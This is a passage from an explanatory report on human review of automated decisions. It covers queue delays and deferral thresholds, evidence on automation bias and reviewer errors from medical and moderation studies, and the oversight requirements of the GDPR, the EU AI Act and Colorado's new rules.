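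Raising arrivals from 9 to 9.5 an hour adds less than 6% to the work but doubles the mean time, because it halves the reviewer's spare capacity. Spare capacity also clears backlogs. If the reviewer misses a morning and 30 cases pile up, catching up takes about 30 hours at 9 arrivals an hour and 60 hours at 9.5. At 10 arrivals an hour, the reviewer has no spare capacity, and the queue has no stable average length.

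The formula assumes that one reviewer takes cases in order of arrival, that cases arrive at random but at a steady average rate, and that every case is reviewed. It also assumes many short reviews and a few very long ones. If every review took exactly six minutes, the mean time would still nearly double, from 33 minutes at 9 arrivals an hour to 63 minutes at 9.5. Bursts of arrivals make waits longer than the formula predicts. The formula doesn't apply to a single large batch. Ten reviewers would need 3.4 working days for the 4,780 cases, and the average case would wait about half that time.

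A small change to the trigger can have a large effect on delay. Suppose a machine scores 200 cases an hour, nearly all correctly, and the scores follow a bell curve. A limit of 2 SDs sends 9.1 cases an hour to the reviewer, who finishes each one an average of 67 minutes after it arrives. A limit of 1.97 SDs sends just under 9.8, and the average rises to more than four hours. At 1.95 SDs, cases arrive faster than the reviewer can clear them.

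### How long real queues take

A university hospital in Çanakkale, Turkey, runs about 270,000 laboratory tests a month. *The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time* compares a month before the hospital's software began releasing results with a month afterwards. The software released 71.1% of test results without human review, but it cleared every result from only 21% of tubes. As with the clotting tests in Shenyang, one failed test is enough to hold a tube. If tests fail independently, four or five tests per tube would explain the gap.

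The median time from accepting a sample to verifying the result fell from 47 to 41 minutes for emergency tests and from 80 to 68 minutes for routine ones. The share of results that missed the laboratory's targets (75 minutes for emergency tests and 240 for routine ones) fell from 6.4% to 5.8%.

These gains are modest for software that took over seven tenths of the decisions, partly because the measured time includes analysis of the sample, which automatic release cannot shorten. The rules also held abnormal results for review when they had barely changed since the patient's last test, which Zhu and colleagues designed their system to avoid. For C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation that hospitals measure repeatedly in very ill patients, only 48.9% of results passed automatically. The laboratory did not compare the software's decisions with specialists' on every sample, so nobody knows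 whether faster release let more errors through.

Delays in content moderation are far longer. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026) analyses 10.6 million labels that the social network Bluesky applied to posts in 2025. Users' apps use these labels to hide posts or show warnings, for example.

| Label | Applied mainly by | Median delay | Slowest 5% took longer than |
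|---|---|---|---|
| Pornography | software | 5.5 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Removal of the post | people | 8.5 hours | 13.8 days |
| Rude | people | 8.4 days | 52.3 days |
| Threat | people | 10.8 days | 58.7 days |
| Intolerant | people | 13.0 days | 80.4 days |

Singh and colleagues inferred who applied each label from the delay itself, which is partly circular, but Bluesky's transparency report confirms that people apply the labels for rudeness, threats and intolerance. A bigger problem is that the delay starts when a user publishes the post, so it includes any time before somebody reported the post, when it was not yet in a queue.

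In *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure*, Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025) used records that platforms filed with the European Union in 2024. They estimated that posts later removed as illegal had stayed up for an average of 6 days on TikTok, 31 on Facebook and 286 on YouTube. Most platforms report a median response of under 24 hours once somebody notifies them, so much of the delay probably comes before a case reaches any reviewer.

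The platforms supply both sets of figures themselves. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) checked the filings of eight large platforms for the second half of 2025, after the EU had introduced common templates, in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*. All eight platforms had problems with consistency and completeness, and some gave conflicting information in different filings.

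### What a delay costs

A wrong decision can keep doing harm while it stands, and often most of the harm comes early. Truong and colleagues simulated how illegal posts spread among about 10,000 accounts, using a network built from real Twitter followers. When the average post came down within nine hours, removal cut the number of people who saw illegal posts and the number of views by about 95% or more. When removal took a day on average, the reduction was only about 60%. After 46 days, removal made almost no difference to how much illegal material was in circulation. The model assumes that illegal posts are as appealing as legal ones, so the exact thresholds are uncertain, but a review that comes after most people have seen a post can't do much good.

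Delay also harms people whose automated result was right, or who did nothing wrong. The IRS, the US tax agency, suspends tax returns that its filters flag. According to CPA Practice Advisor's *Taxpayer Advocate Tells Congress About IRS Hits and Misses This Tax Season*, the IRS suspended more than 14 million individual returns during one filing season. More than a million taxpayers didn't receive their refunds within the normal processing time and waited about five and a half weeks on average. The Taxpayer Advocate Service (2026), an independent office within the IRS, said some people waited weeks or months for money they needed for rent, food or medical bills.

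Cases of suspected identity theft take longer still. TheTaxBook's *National Taxpayer Advocate Issues Mid-Year Report to Congress* describes a season in which the IRS flagged about 2.1 million such returns and asked the taxpayers to prove who they were before it paid them. These cases typically took several months to resolve. Some of the returns were presumably fraudulent, but honest taxpayers had to wait as well.

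False alarms therefore delay people's results as well as taking up reviewers' time. If ten reviewers work through the two-SD queue while every flagged result is on hold, the average case waits about 1.7 working days. Of the 4,780 cases, 4,459 are false alarms. For each of the 320 errors corrected, reviewers spend about 45 minutes, and people whose results were wrongly flagged wait a total of about 24 working days.

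A slow queue also means the organisation learns about problems with its scorer later. Suppose a scorer handles 1,000 cases a day and an update makes it misjudge 2% of them in a new way. If reviewers are a week behind, the scorer will make about 140 of these errors before anyone sees the first. Organisations that use reviewers' decisions to retrain the scorer or adjust its confidence scores will also be using old cases.

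### What happens to a case while it waits

An organisation can hold a flagged case, release it provisionally or apply a default decision after a set time. The IRS, for example, holds refunds. Social networks usually release posts provisionally, leaving them visible until a person decides, unless the software has already removed them.

The better choice depends on which mistake does more harm per hour. Let p again be the chance that the automated score is right, w the hourly harm of acting on a wrong score, and d the hourly harm of withholding a right one. Holding the case is better when

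(1 − p)w > pd

If p, the chance that a flagged score is right, is 0.9, holding the score makes sense only when using a wrong score does more than nine times as much harm per hour as withholding a right one. A flagged refund may meet that test, because the IRS may never recover money that it pays to a thief. A flagged essay probably doesn't if the school can correct the mark before anyone uses it.

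Truong and colleagues suggest that platforms immediately remove only obviously illegal posts and show doubtful ones to fewer people while assessing them. Reducing a post's reach limits the harm if the post is illegal and does less damage to its author than removal would if it is legal.

Provisional decisions can also be unfair to people. Bluesky has a label for sexual themes in art, which it has mostly applied after users appealed the software's misclassification of their pictures. In 2025, the median delay between posting and receiving that label was 10.8 days. The software's mistaken label was probably still in force for at least part of that time.

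An organisation can limit the wait by setting a default, such as letting the automated score take effect if nobody has reviewed the case within four hours. In the queue with 9.5 arrivals an hour, up to 13.5% of flagged cases would go unreviewed. The true share would be lower because dropping late cases shortens the queue for the rest. If the organisation counts those cases as reviewed, it will overestimate its capture rate, and its queue will appear to run on time however few reviewers it employs.

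### Which case to review first

Reviewing the oldest cases first is easy to explain and treats everyone alike, but urgent cases have to wait behind trivial ones. Reviewing the most severe cases first avoids this, but in a busy queue reviewers may never reach the mild ones.

Ranking cases by severity alone also ignores how long each takes to review. Suppose case A does 12 units of harm per hour and takes 30 minutes to review, while case B does 8 units per hour and takes 10 minutes. Reviewing A first allows 11.3 units of harm before both are finished. Reviewing B first allows 9.3, because A waits only 10 minutes. Under what engineers call the cμ rule, reviewers multiply each case's hourly harm by the rate at which they can clear it, and start with the highest product. This order is optimal when each case's hourly harm is known and constant. In a review queue, the hourly harm should account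 for the chance that the automated score is wrong, since reviewing a correct score prevents no harm.

On social networks, the harm from each hour of delay changes as a post gains or loses viewers. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues, 2025) lists three ways platforms order posts for review. One ranks posts by how likely they are to break the rules. The other two multiply that likelihood by a post's recent views or by its predicted future views.

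Gocmen and colleagues show that it can be better to wait before reviewing the post that looks most harmful. In their example, one text post and one video arrive in each period, and reviewers can check one post per period. An unreviewed text post does 2 units of harm in each of five periods. An unreviewed video does 3 units in its first period. Half the videos then do no more harm, while the other half go viral and do 6 units in each of the next four periods. A new video does more harm in the current period than a text post and is expected to do more in total (15 units against 10), so ranking by either recent views or future views puts it first. The text posts then go unreviewed and do 10 units of harm per period.

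The reviewer could instead leave each video for one period, then review it if it has gone viral or check a text post if it hasn't. Every video now costs 3 units, but only half the text posts go unreviewed, so the average cost falls to 8 units per period.

A practical version of this policy ranks posts by

chance of breaking the rules × (views in the last period + predicted future views, up to a cap)

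The cap keeps a small chance of enormous popularity from dominating the ranking. In simulations with real viewing histories of YouTube videos but invented probabilities of rule-breaking, this ordering reduced views of rule-breaking posts by at least 3.6% compared with the three existing orderings. Reviewers could have prevented the same number of views in 11% to 20% fewer hours. Two of the four researchers work at Meta, which owns Facebook, but the simulations do not show results from Meta's own queues.

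### Sending fewer cases when the queue is long

If cases arrive faster than reviewers can clear them, reviewing them in a better order won't stop the queue from growing. The trigger for flagging cases then has to be stricter, even if every flagged case would be worth reviewing on its own, because each new case delays others. In the simple queue model, one extra case adds about μ ÷ (μ − λ)² hours to the total time all cases spend in the system, where μ is the number of cases a reviewer can clear per hour and λ is the number that arrive per hour. For a reviewer who clears 10 cases an hour, that is 24 minutes at 5 arrivals an hour, 10 hours at 9 and 40 hours at 9.5.

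The cost rule for confidence scores can include at least the delay to the case itself. Suppose each hour a case spends in the queue costs q, and b cases are already there. A new case will take about (b + 1) ÷ μ hours, so review is worthwhile when

1 − p > h + (c + q(b + 1)/μ) ÷ C

In the earlier example, reviewers got 5% of cases wrong (h), a review cost 2 (c) and an error cost 50 (C). If waiting costs 1 per hour and reviewers clear 10 cases an hour, the confidence threshold is about 0.91 when the queue is empty, as before. It falls to 0.81 with 50 cases in the queue and to 0.71 with 100. Counting the delay to later cases would lower the threshold further.

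*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) describes a trigger of this kind for social networks. The software decides whether to keep or remove each new post and, separately, whether to send it to a person. For each type of post, it estimates the harm that a review could prevent over the post's lifetime and multiplies it by a fixed weight. It sends the post to review only if the result is at least as large as the number of posts of that type already waiting. If the weighted harm is 7.2, for example, the software sends the post when up to seven posts of that type are in the queue. Otherwise, the software's own decision stands.

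Lykouris and Weng compared this policy with five that ignored the queue. One used only software, one sent every post to people, two always sent one particular type of post, and the fifth adjusted to the average rate of arrivals and the number of reviewers on duty. In the simulation, nine reviewers were on duty most of the time and two for the rest, and posts arrived faster than even nine could clear them. Lykouris and Weng measured each policy's regret, which is its extra loss compared with an ideal benchmark that had the same reviewing capacity. The queue-sensitive policy's regret stayed close to zero, while the other policies' regret was much higher and generally grew in proportion to how long posts stayed in circulation. Even the policy that adjusted to staffing levels did worse, because it relied on averages and couldn't respond when chance produced a long queue.

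A trigger that considers only the queue and the case at hand can stop the scorer from learning. In another of their simulations, one type of post was harmful 95% of the time, but the software had not learned this. The estimated benefit of reviewing such posts never outweighed the long queue of other posts, so reviewers saw none of them and the software never learned to remove them. Lykouris and Weng solve this by reserving a priority place in the queue for posts the software would learn from, one at a time.

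Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, study a language model that can answer a question or pass it to an expert. Their policy estimates how often the model is right at each level of confidence. It sends a question to the expert only if the expected penalty for a wrong answer is greater than the penalty for the review plus the delay it will cause, now and later. It starts with deliberately low estimates of the model's accuracy, so it consults experts often at first and learns from their answers.

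They tested the policy on 50,000 medical exam questions and compared it with policies that ignored the queue. When the experts were slow, with a 20% chance of finishing a question before the next one arrived, the policies that ignored the queue kept it full 41% to 56% of the time. Their regret was more than 200 times that of the best queue-sensitive version. When experts always finished before the next question arrived, that version had the same regret as its counterpart that ignored the queue.

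In a separate simulation, Saketos and colleagues raised the penalty for waiting a hundredfold, which shortened the queue but led to more wrong answers. The average queue fell from 2.8 questions to 0.2, and the share sent to experts fell from 50% to 23%. Accuracy dropped from 91% to 81%, compared with 68% for the model alone. Both this study and Lykouris and Weng's assume that reviewers are always right, which exaggerates the value of each review.

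*Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (Wu, Kher and Smyth, 2026) applies a similar idea to work shared among several people and AI systems. It gives each person or system a penalty that rises when they receive more than their set share of cases.

All these policies can treat identical cases differently, depending on how many others are waiting. Under the extended cost rule above, a case with a confidence of 0.85 goes to a person only if 28 or fewer cases are waiting. Of two applicants with the same file, one who applied on a quiet morning could get a review while one who applied after a holiday does not. The second applicant is more likely to be left with a machine's mistake. A fraudster who knows how the trigger works could also submit claims when the queue is longest.

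An organisation can limit the unfairness by always reviewing the cases where an error would do the most damage and changing the threshold only for the rest. It should also record the threshold and queue length with each decision, so it can later go back to cases it would have reviewed on a quieter day. A moving threshold is easy to justify for a social network, where a late review may achieve little, but much harder to justify for an exam, where pupils' marks have to be comparable and the organisers can usually delay the results or pay for overtime instead.

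## What reviewers get wrong

Extra reviewers and overtime can shorten a queue, but they reduce errors only if the reviewers decide well. A reviewer can err by accepting a wrong score or overriding a correct one.

In the batch of 100,000 scores with errors of 1 SD, the two-SD rule flags 320 wrong scores and 4,459 correct ones for review. Suppose reviewers fix 70% of the wrong scores and wrongly override 5% of the correct ones. They would fix 224 scores and introduce 223 new errors, so 239 hours of reading would leave the batch with one fewer wrong score.

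Even a 5% error rate matters because this queue holds 14 correct scores for every wrong one. The table shows how the same reviewers would do on the other queues from that example.

| Size of each error | Limit | Cases reviewed | Wrong scores repaired | Correct scores spoiled | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 SD | 2 SD | 4,779 | 224 | 223 | 1 |
| 1 SD | 3 SD | 311 | 32 | 13 | 19 |
| 3 SD | 2 SD | 6,142 | 1,178 | 223 | 955 |
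| 3 SD | 3 SD | 1,265 | 700 | 13 | 687 |

When errors are small, these reviewers do more good with 311 cases than with 4,779. Review removes more errors than it adds only if the share of correct scores that reviewers override is below

share of wrong scores they fix × yield ÷ (1 − yield)

With a yield of 6.7% and 70% of errors fixed, the limit is 5.0%. With a yield of 27%, it is 26%.

The override log would list 447 overrides, or 9.4% of the queue, and a manager who assumed each one was a correction would credit the reviewers with twice as many corrections as they made. Counting mistakes also gives them equal weight, although changing a correct 60 to 62 does less harm than leaving a mistaken zero in place. A reviewer may also spot an error but replace it with another wrong score.

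### Accepting the machine's errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Psychologists first described it in aviation. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest estimate of this bias. In the experiment, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating of how suspicious the image looked. They believed the suggestions came from a new AI product. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

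| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists misjudged more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. The study compared right suggestions with wrong ones, so it doesn't show how many of these mammograms the radiologists would have misread with no suggestion. The "AI" was also wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate.

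Wrong suggestions can mislead reviewers even when they are free to ignore them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The doctors, all trained in using AI, diagnosed six cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions if they wished. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the suggestions for three cases. AI-Rx, a health newsletter, reports that this group's average accuracy was 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the group with sound suggestions. It gives the effect as 14 percentage points, which is larger than the 11.6-point gap between the averages, possibly because of a statistical adjustment. Since only half of the cases had planted errors in their suggestions, the loss of accuracy on those cases was probably about twice the average.

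Some of this may be ordinary deference to advice. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) reports a randomised study in which hospital doctors on a medical faculty followed recommendations at almost the same rate whether they thought a specialist or an AI had written them. If that holds for reviewers generally, telling them a score came from a machine won't make them check it more carefully.

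### Heart sounds and a failing AI

A review queue is supposed to protect people when an accurate scorer becomes unreliable. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether doctors could provide that protection. Each of the 48 participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with a recommendation from an AI. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but had edited its recommendations by hand to make them steadily worse. The recommendations were correct for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last ten, the sound and the graph on the screen also came from different recordings, as an extra clue that the system was malfunctioning.

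Half of the participants saw the recommendation before they classified each sound. The other half classified it and rated their confidence first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. Schlicker and colleagues expected this second arrangement to help. Psychologists call it cognitive forcing, because it makes people think about the case before they see the machine's answer.

Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last three blocks, participants were more accurate than the AI but less accurate than the second group was before seeing the AI's answers. The second group's unaided accuracy did not fall significantly during the experiment, so harder recordings are unlikely to explain the decline.

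The AI was wrong about every recording in the last block, so the 58% is also the share of its errors that participants overrode. They accepted the other 42%, and would have accepted half if they had ignored the AI and guessed at random.

The first block also contains evidence of unjustified overrides. The AI was right on nine of the ten recordings, but participants were right on only 81%. They must have rejected between about 10% of the correct recommendations, if they all accepted the wrong one, and about 21%, if they all caught it. At the 10% rate, reviewers of the two-SD queue would make about 420 correct scores wrong, nearly twice the 224 wrong scores they correct in the example.

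Deciding before seeing the AI's answer did not help. In the last block, people who decided first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Each group had 24 people and individuals differed widely, so the margin of error on that 13-point gap is about 14 points either way. The result is therefore not good evidence that deciding first does harm.

Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 said so when asked directly about changes. Among those who answered first, confidence in their unaided judgement fell faster than trust in the AI, although their accuracy had held up. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led people to doubt themselves instead of the AI.

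The trial has important limits. Eighteen participants were final-year medical students, although experience made no difference to the results. Participants heard isolated recordings, with no patient to examine and no other test results. The blocks always came in the same order, so the effects of a worsening AI are hard to separate from the effects of time. The mismatched sound and picture in the last block may also account for part of the result there. The AI's error rate ranged from 10% to 100%, so the trial provides little evidence about a scorer that is wrong once in a hundred cases, whose errors may be even harder to notice.

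### Overriding a correct score

Reviewers can also trust themselves too much. *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* tested five cardiologists on 200 heart ultrasound scans, half of which showed a severely narrowed aortic valve according to an expert panel. Without AI help, the cardiologists misdiagnosed 20.6% of the severe cases. The AI gave every severe case a high probability of being severe, so cardiologists who followed it would have missed none. But with its help, they misdiagnosed only slightly fewer, and the study's main measure of accuracy did not improve significantly.

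The AI also highlighted some moderate cases, so following it blindly would have had a downside. With its help, the cardiologists became faster and more consistent, and referred severe cases for further tests more appropriately. But when they disagreed with the AI and it was correct, they often kept their own answer.

The online panels in Shi and colleagues' study of AI oversight made both kinds of error at high rates. Better reviewers would reduce both rates, but urging people to be more sceptical or more trusting is likely to lower one and raise the other.

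In the two-SD queue, a small rise in wrong overrides can outweigh a larger rise in corrected errors. If a warning about automation bias raises the share of errors that reviewers fix from 70% to 80%, they correct another 32 scores. But if it also raises the share of correct scores they override from 5% to 6%, they make another 45 scores wrong.

### Rare errors

If 6.7% of the scores in a queue are wrong, reviewers who approve everything will be right 93% of the time. They also get little practice at recognising errors, and people are more likely to miss what they rarely see. In a 2005 study, *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

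Professionals show the same effect. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of an American hospital over nine months. Cancer was still rare in the radiologists' daily work, and they missed 30% of the planted cancers. Six radiologists later read all 100 mammograms in a session where half showed cancer, and they missed 12% of the same cancers.

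A trigger with a low yield therefore gives reviewers more correct scores that they might wrongly change, and it probably makes them worse at catching the incorrect ones. A stricter trigger would help with both problems, but it would also leave more errors unreviewed.

### Time, fatigue and information

AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on health-care quality, warns that automation bias is a particular risk under time pressure and high workloads. It adds that hospitals often introduce AI to save clinicians effort, but that clinicians save that effort partly by checking the AI's output less carefully. At three minutes a case, a reviewer in the two-SD queue reads 140 cases in a seven-hour day, of which only nine or ten are wrongly scored. Cutting the time to two minutes would save 80 hours across the queue, but if it lowered the share of errors fixed from 70% to 60%, reviewers would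 correct 32 fewer scores and leave the batch worse than it was without review.

The largest experiment on whether fatigue makes reviewers miss errors found no effect. In England, two people read each screening mammogram, usually working through a batch in the same order, so if attention fades, both will be at their worst on the same women's images. In *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings of Screening Mammograms* (2016), Taylor-Phillips and colleagues had the second reader work backwards through half of the batches. The trial covered nearly 1.2 million women at 46 centres. Readers found cancer in 0.88% of women when they used opposite orders and in 0.87% when they used the same order, and detection did not decline as a session went on.

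Those batches were short, typically about 35 women, and the readers were specialists who could take breaks, so the result doesn't prove that someone can review essays for seven hours without tiring. It still suggests that managers should check their own records for a decline before reorganising shifts to prevent one.

Reviewers also make mistakes because they lack information. *Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests Read With and Without Clinical Information* (Loy and Irwig, 2004) reviewed experiments in which people read the same medical tests with and without details about the patient. The details generally helped readers find more disease without raising more false alarms. Likewise, in Lonkar's invented bank statement, a reviewer who saw only the digits would not have noticed the missing minus sign.

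An explanation from the machine is a riskier kind of information to give reviewers. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's Department of Biomedical Informatics, describes a study in which almost 800 people judged skin conditions with an AI that explained its reasoning. The explanations raised laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. Primary care doctors did not show this pattern, which suggests that people need some knowledge to tell a good explanation from one that only sounds good. An organisation that staffs its review queue with casual workers may do better to show them the evidence without the machine's explanation.

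### When experts disagree

Experts often disagree about the right answer to a case. *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens* (Elmore and colleagues, 2015) compared the diagnoses of 115 American pathologists with those that three experts had agreed on after discussion. Each pathologist read slides from 60 of the 240 breast biopsies in the study. Their diagnoses matched the experts' in 75% of readings overall, and in 96% of readings for invasive cancer but only 48% for atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer). Before their discussion, the three experts had been unanimous on only three quarters of the biopsies.

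A queue that selects difficult cases will contain many like the atypia slides. When a reviewer changes the machine's score on such a case, the final result may depend mostly on who reviewed it. Similarly, most of the errors that remained after AI help in the heart-valve study were in patients whose valve was severely narrowed but had an unexpectedly small pressure difference across it. The usual measurements conflict in these patients, so the cardiologists may have had reasons for rejecting the AI's answer.

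Better training or more time will not remove this kind of disagreement. An organisation can write clearer scoring rules or have a panel settle disputed cases. It can also let reviewers mark a case as undecidable, as Lonkar's design does, instead of making them keep or change the score.

### Hiding the automated score

The simplest protection against automation bias is to hide the machine's score from the reviewer. In the heart-sound trial, deciding first did not help, but participants then saw the AI's recommendation and could change their answers. In the last three blocks, their first answers were better than their final ones, so hiding the recommendation throughout would have improved the results.

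Hiding the machine's score from the reviewer would not always help. If the reviewer's score replaces the machine's, every mistake the reviewer makes goes into the records, including mistakes on cases that the machine got right. Participants in the first block of the trial would have needed an unaided accuracy above 90% to beat the AI. Hiding the score therefore works best in a queue with a high yield, or when a third person settles any differences. With numerical scores, the organisation also has to decide how large a difference counts as a disagreement, since two careful people may give the same essay 61 and 63.

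Cognitive forcing has worked elsewhere. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos asked 199 people to make decisions about food with an AI's help. Some had to make their own decision first, wait for the AI's answer or ask to see it. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw the AI's answer and explanation straight away, although they liked the most effective designs least. Choosing ingredients is very different from listening to hearts, and neither experiment shows whether the method would work for reviewers who do the same task every day.

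### Adding a second reader

A second reader can be valuable for checking overrides. In the two-SD queue, the first reviewer proposes 447 overrides, half of them mistaken. Suppose a second person reads only those cases, without knowing what the first decided, and an override stands only if both want it. If the second reader has the same error rates and makes mistakes independently, the pair correct 157 wrong scores and spoil 11 right ones. The net gain rises from one score to 146, with 9% more reading.

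If two people read every case and either can override the score, they correct 291 wrong scores and make 435 correct ones wrong, which leaves the batch with about 144 more wrong scores than before review.

The weak assumption is that the two readers make mistakes independently. An essay that misled the first reader may well mislead the second. If the second reader confirms half of the mistaken overrides instead of 5%, the pair spoil about 111 scores and the net gain is about 46. Readers who work together may be even less independent. In *Aircrews and Automation Bias* (2001), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots in a flight simulator. Crews of two were misled by the automation's errors, as pilots flying alone had been. Neither training about automation bias nor on-screen prompts to verify the automation's information made a difference.

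### Planted errors, feedback and rotation

If reviewers miss errors because errors are rare, an organisation can make them more common by adding cases with known errors. *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (Wolfe and colleagues, 2007) tested several ways to stop people missing rare targets. Most failed, but people missed fewer targets when the search was interrupted by short bursts of practice in which targets were common and people learned at once whether they had been right. They continued to search well after targets became rare again.

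The same experiments showed that rarity changes how readily people report a target, not how well they can distinguish it from other things. Practice with planted errors is therefore likely to make reviewers override more scores, both wrong and correct. Adding 500 known errors to the two-SD queue would more than double the share of wrong scores in it, to 15.5%, and add 25 hours of review. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many more correct scores reviewers would override. Including some correct scores that look suspicious, and telling reviewers when they override one, might reduce those mistakes.

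Feedback needs to be clear enough to learn from. Khusainov (2026), writing for the Russian news site Medical Insider, describes two online experiments by Vinas, Blanco and Matute with 223 doctors. The doctors used a new drug to treat imaginary patients with a rare disease. An AI classified each patient as more or less likely to respond, and after each decision the doctors learned whether the patient had recovered. The results contradicted the AI's classification, but many doctors kept following it, and in one experiment they failed to notice that the drug had no effect. Individual recoveries were poor feedback because a patient can recover without treatment. A reviewer who learns that a loan was repaid has the same problem, since many loans that a careful lender would refuse are also repaid.

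There is less evidence for rotating reviewers between tasks. Rotation makes sense if performance declines over a shift, but the mammography trial found no such decline. It might still stop one reviewer's habits from affecting every case of a certain kind, but it also takes people away from work they have learned to do well.

### When people and machines do better together

In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than whichever was better alone. The losses came mainly in tasks that involved making decisions. The combination tended to do better than people alone when people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. An organisation with an accurate automated scorer may therefore lose accuracy by having people second-guess it,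 as happened in the first block of the heart-sound trial.

Accuracy depends on how the work is divided, though. In *Combining the Strengths of Radiologists and AI for Breast Cancer Screening* (2022), Leibig and colleagues simulated a system that decides only the mammograms it is confident about and leaves the rest to a radiologist. The AI alone was less accurate than an average radiologist, but dividing the work raised sensitivity (the share of cancers found) by 2.6 percentage points and specificity (the share of healthy women correctly cleared) by 1.0 point compared with radiologists alone. The AI decided 63% of the cases. The simulation used past readings, so it could not show how radiologists would behave if they saw only the difficult cases.

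A Swedish trial, Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence, tested a related arrangement with real patients. Lång and colleagues reported its first results in 2023. For about 40,000 women, an AI decided whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram and marked suspicious areas for them. For another 40,000, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. Radiologists detected 244 cancers in the AI group and 203 in the other, with the same rate of false positives and 44% less reading in the AI group. No group was screened by AI alone, so the trial can't show that the combination was better than both AI alone and radiologists alone. It does show that people can work well with a machine when they know their task, read every case and get more help with the riskiest ones. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, very unlike a queue that leaves most scores unread.

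### What the law asks of a reviewer

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly serious effects. There are exceptions, such as explicit consent, but the person can then still ask for human intervention and contest the decision. Under guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. A token check doesn't count as human involvement. The UK has since rewritten its version of the article around whether human involvement is "meaningful". The ICO's audit toolkit adds a manageable caseload and a documented test of the reviewers' work.

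A review queue covers only part of what Article 22 is about. In the batch of 100,000, people look at 4,779 cases and the machine alone decides the other 95,221, however good the reviewers are.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to high-risk systems, such as those that score exams or job applications. Providers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, interpret their output, override it and stop the system. The article names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to remain aware of it. When police or others use AI to identify people from biometric data at a distance, at least two competent people must normally confirm the match separately. Under Article 26, organisations that use a high-risk system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Most of these duties were originally due to start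 in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the start to December 2027 at the latest, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

Colorado has the most detailed conditions. Its law on automated decisions takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, as Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains, replaces a 2024 act that the state never put into practice. The state's attorney general adopted rules for it on 19 November 2026. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, quotes them at length for recruiters. If an employer looks at an AI's score before or during a hiring decision, the state presumes that the score materially influenced the result, which brings the tool under the law. The employer can rebut this with evidence that the person deciding

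- analysed substantial information other than the score;
- had the time reasonably necessary to do so;
- had the authority to conduct their own review;
- had the expertise for it.

Evidence that the employer has overruled the AI also counts. This could reward the wrong behaviour, because an employer can produce it by overriding a few correct scores.

Under a separate set of rules, people who have already had a bad result, such as a rejected application, can ask for a human review. The company must confirm the review within 10 days and finish it within 45, and AI "may not assist" in it. The right applies only to the extent commercially reasonable, and the adopted rules specify when a company may refuse, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, the August draft required an independent reviewer who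 could approve, modify or override the decision. Where feasible, the reviewer could not be the original decision-maker or that person's subordinate.

Nobody has yet tested these rules in practice. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and companies have 60 days to fix a violation. A court has suspended enforcement until two weeks after it rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI.

### The legal conditions against the evidence

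Colorado's presumption fits the experiments well. Participants in the heart-sound trial changed correct first answers after seeing a wrong recommendation, so it is reasonable to assume that a score influences anyone who sees it. The ban on AI assistance also fits the experiments, as long as the reviewer doesn't see the original score.

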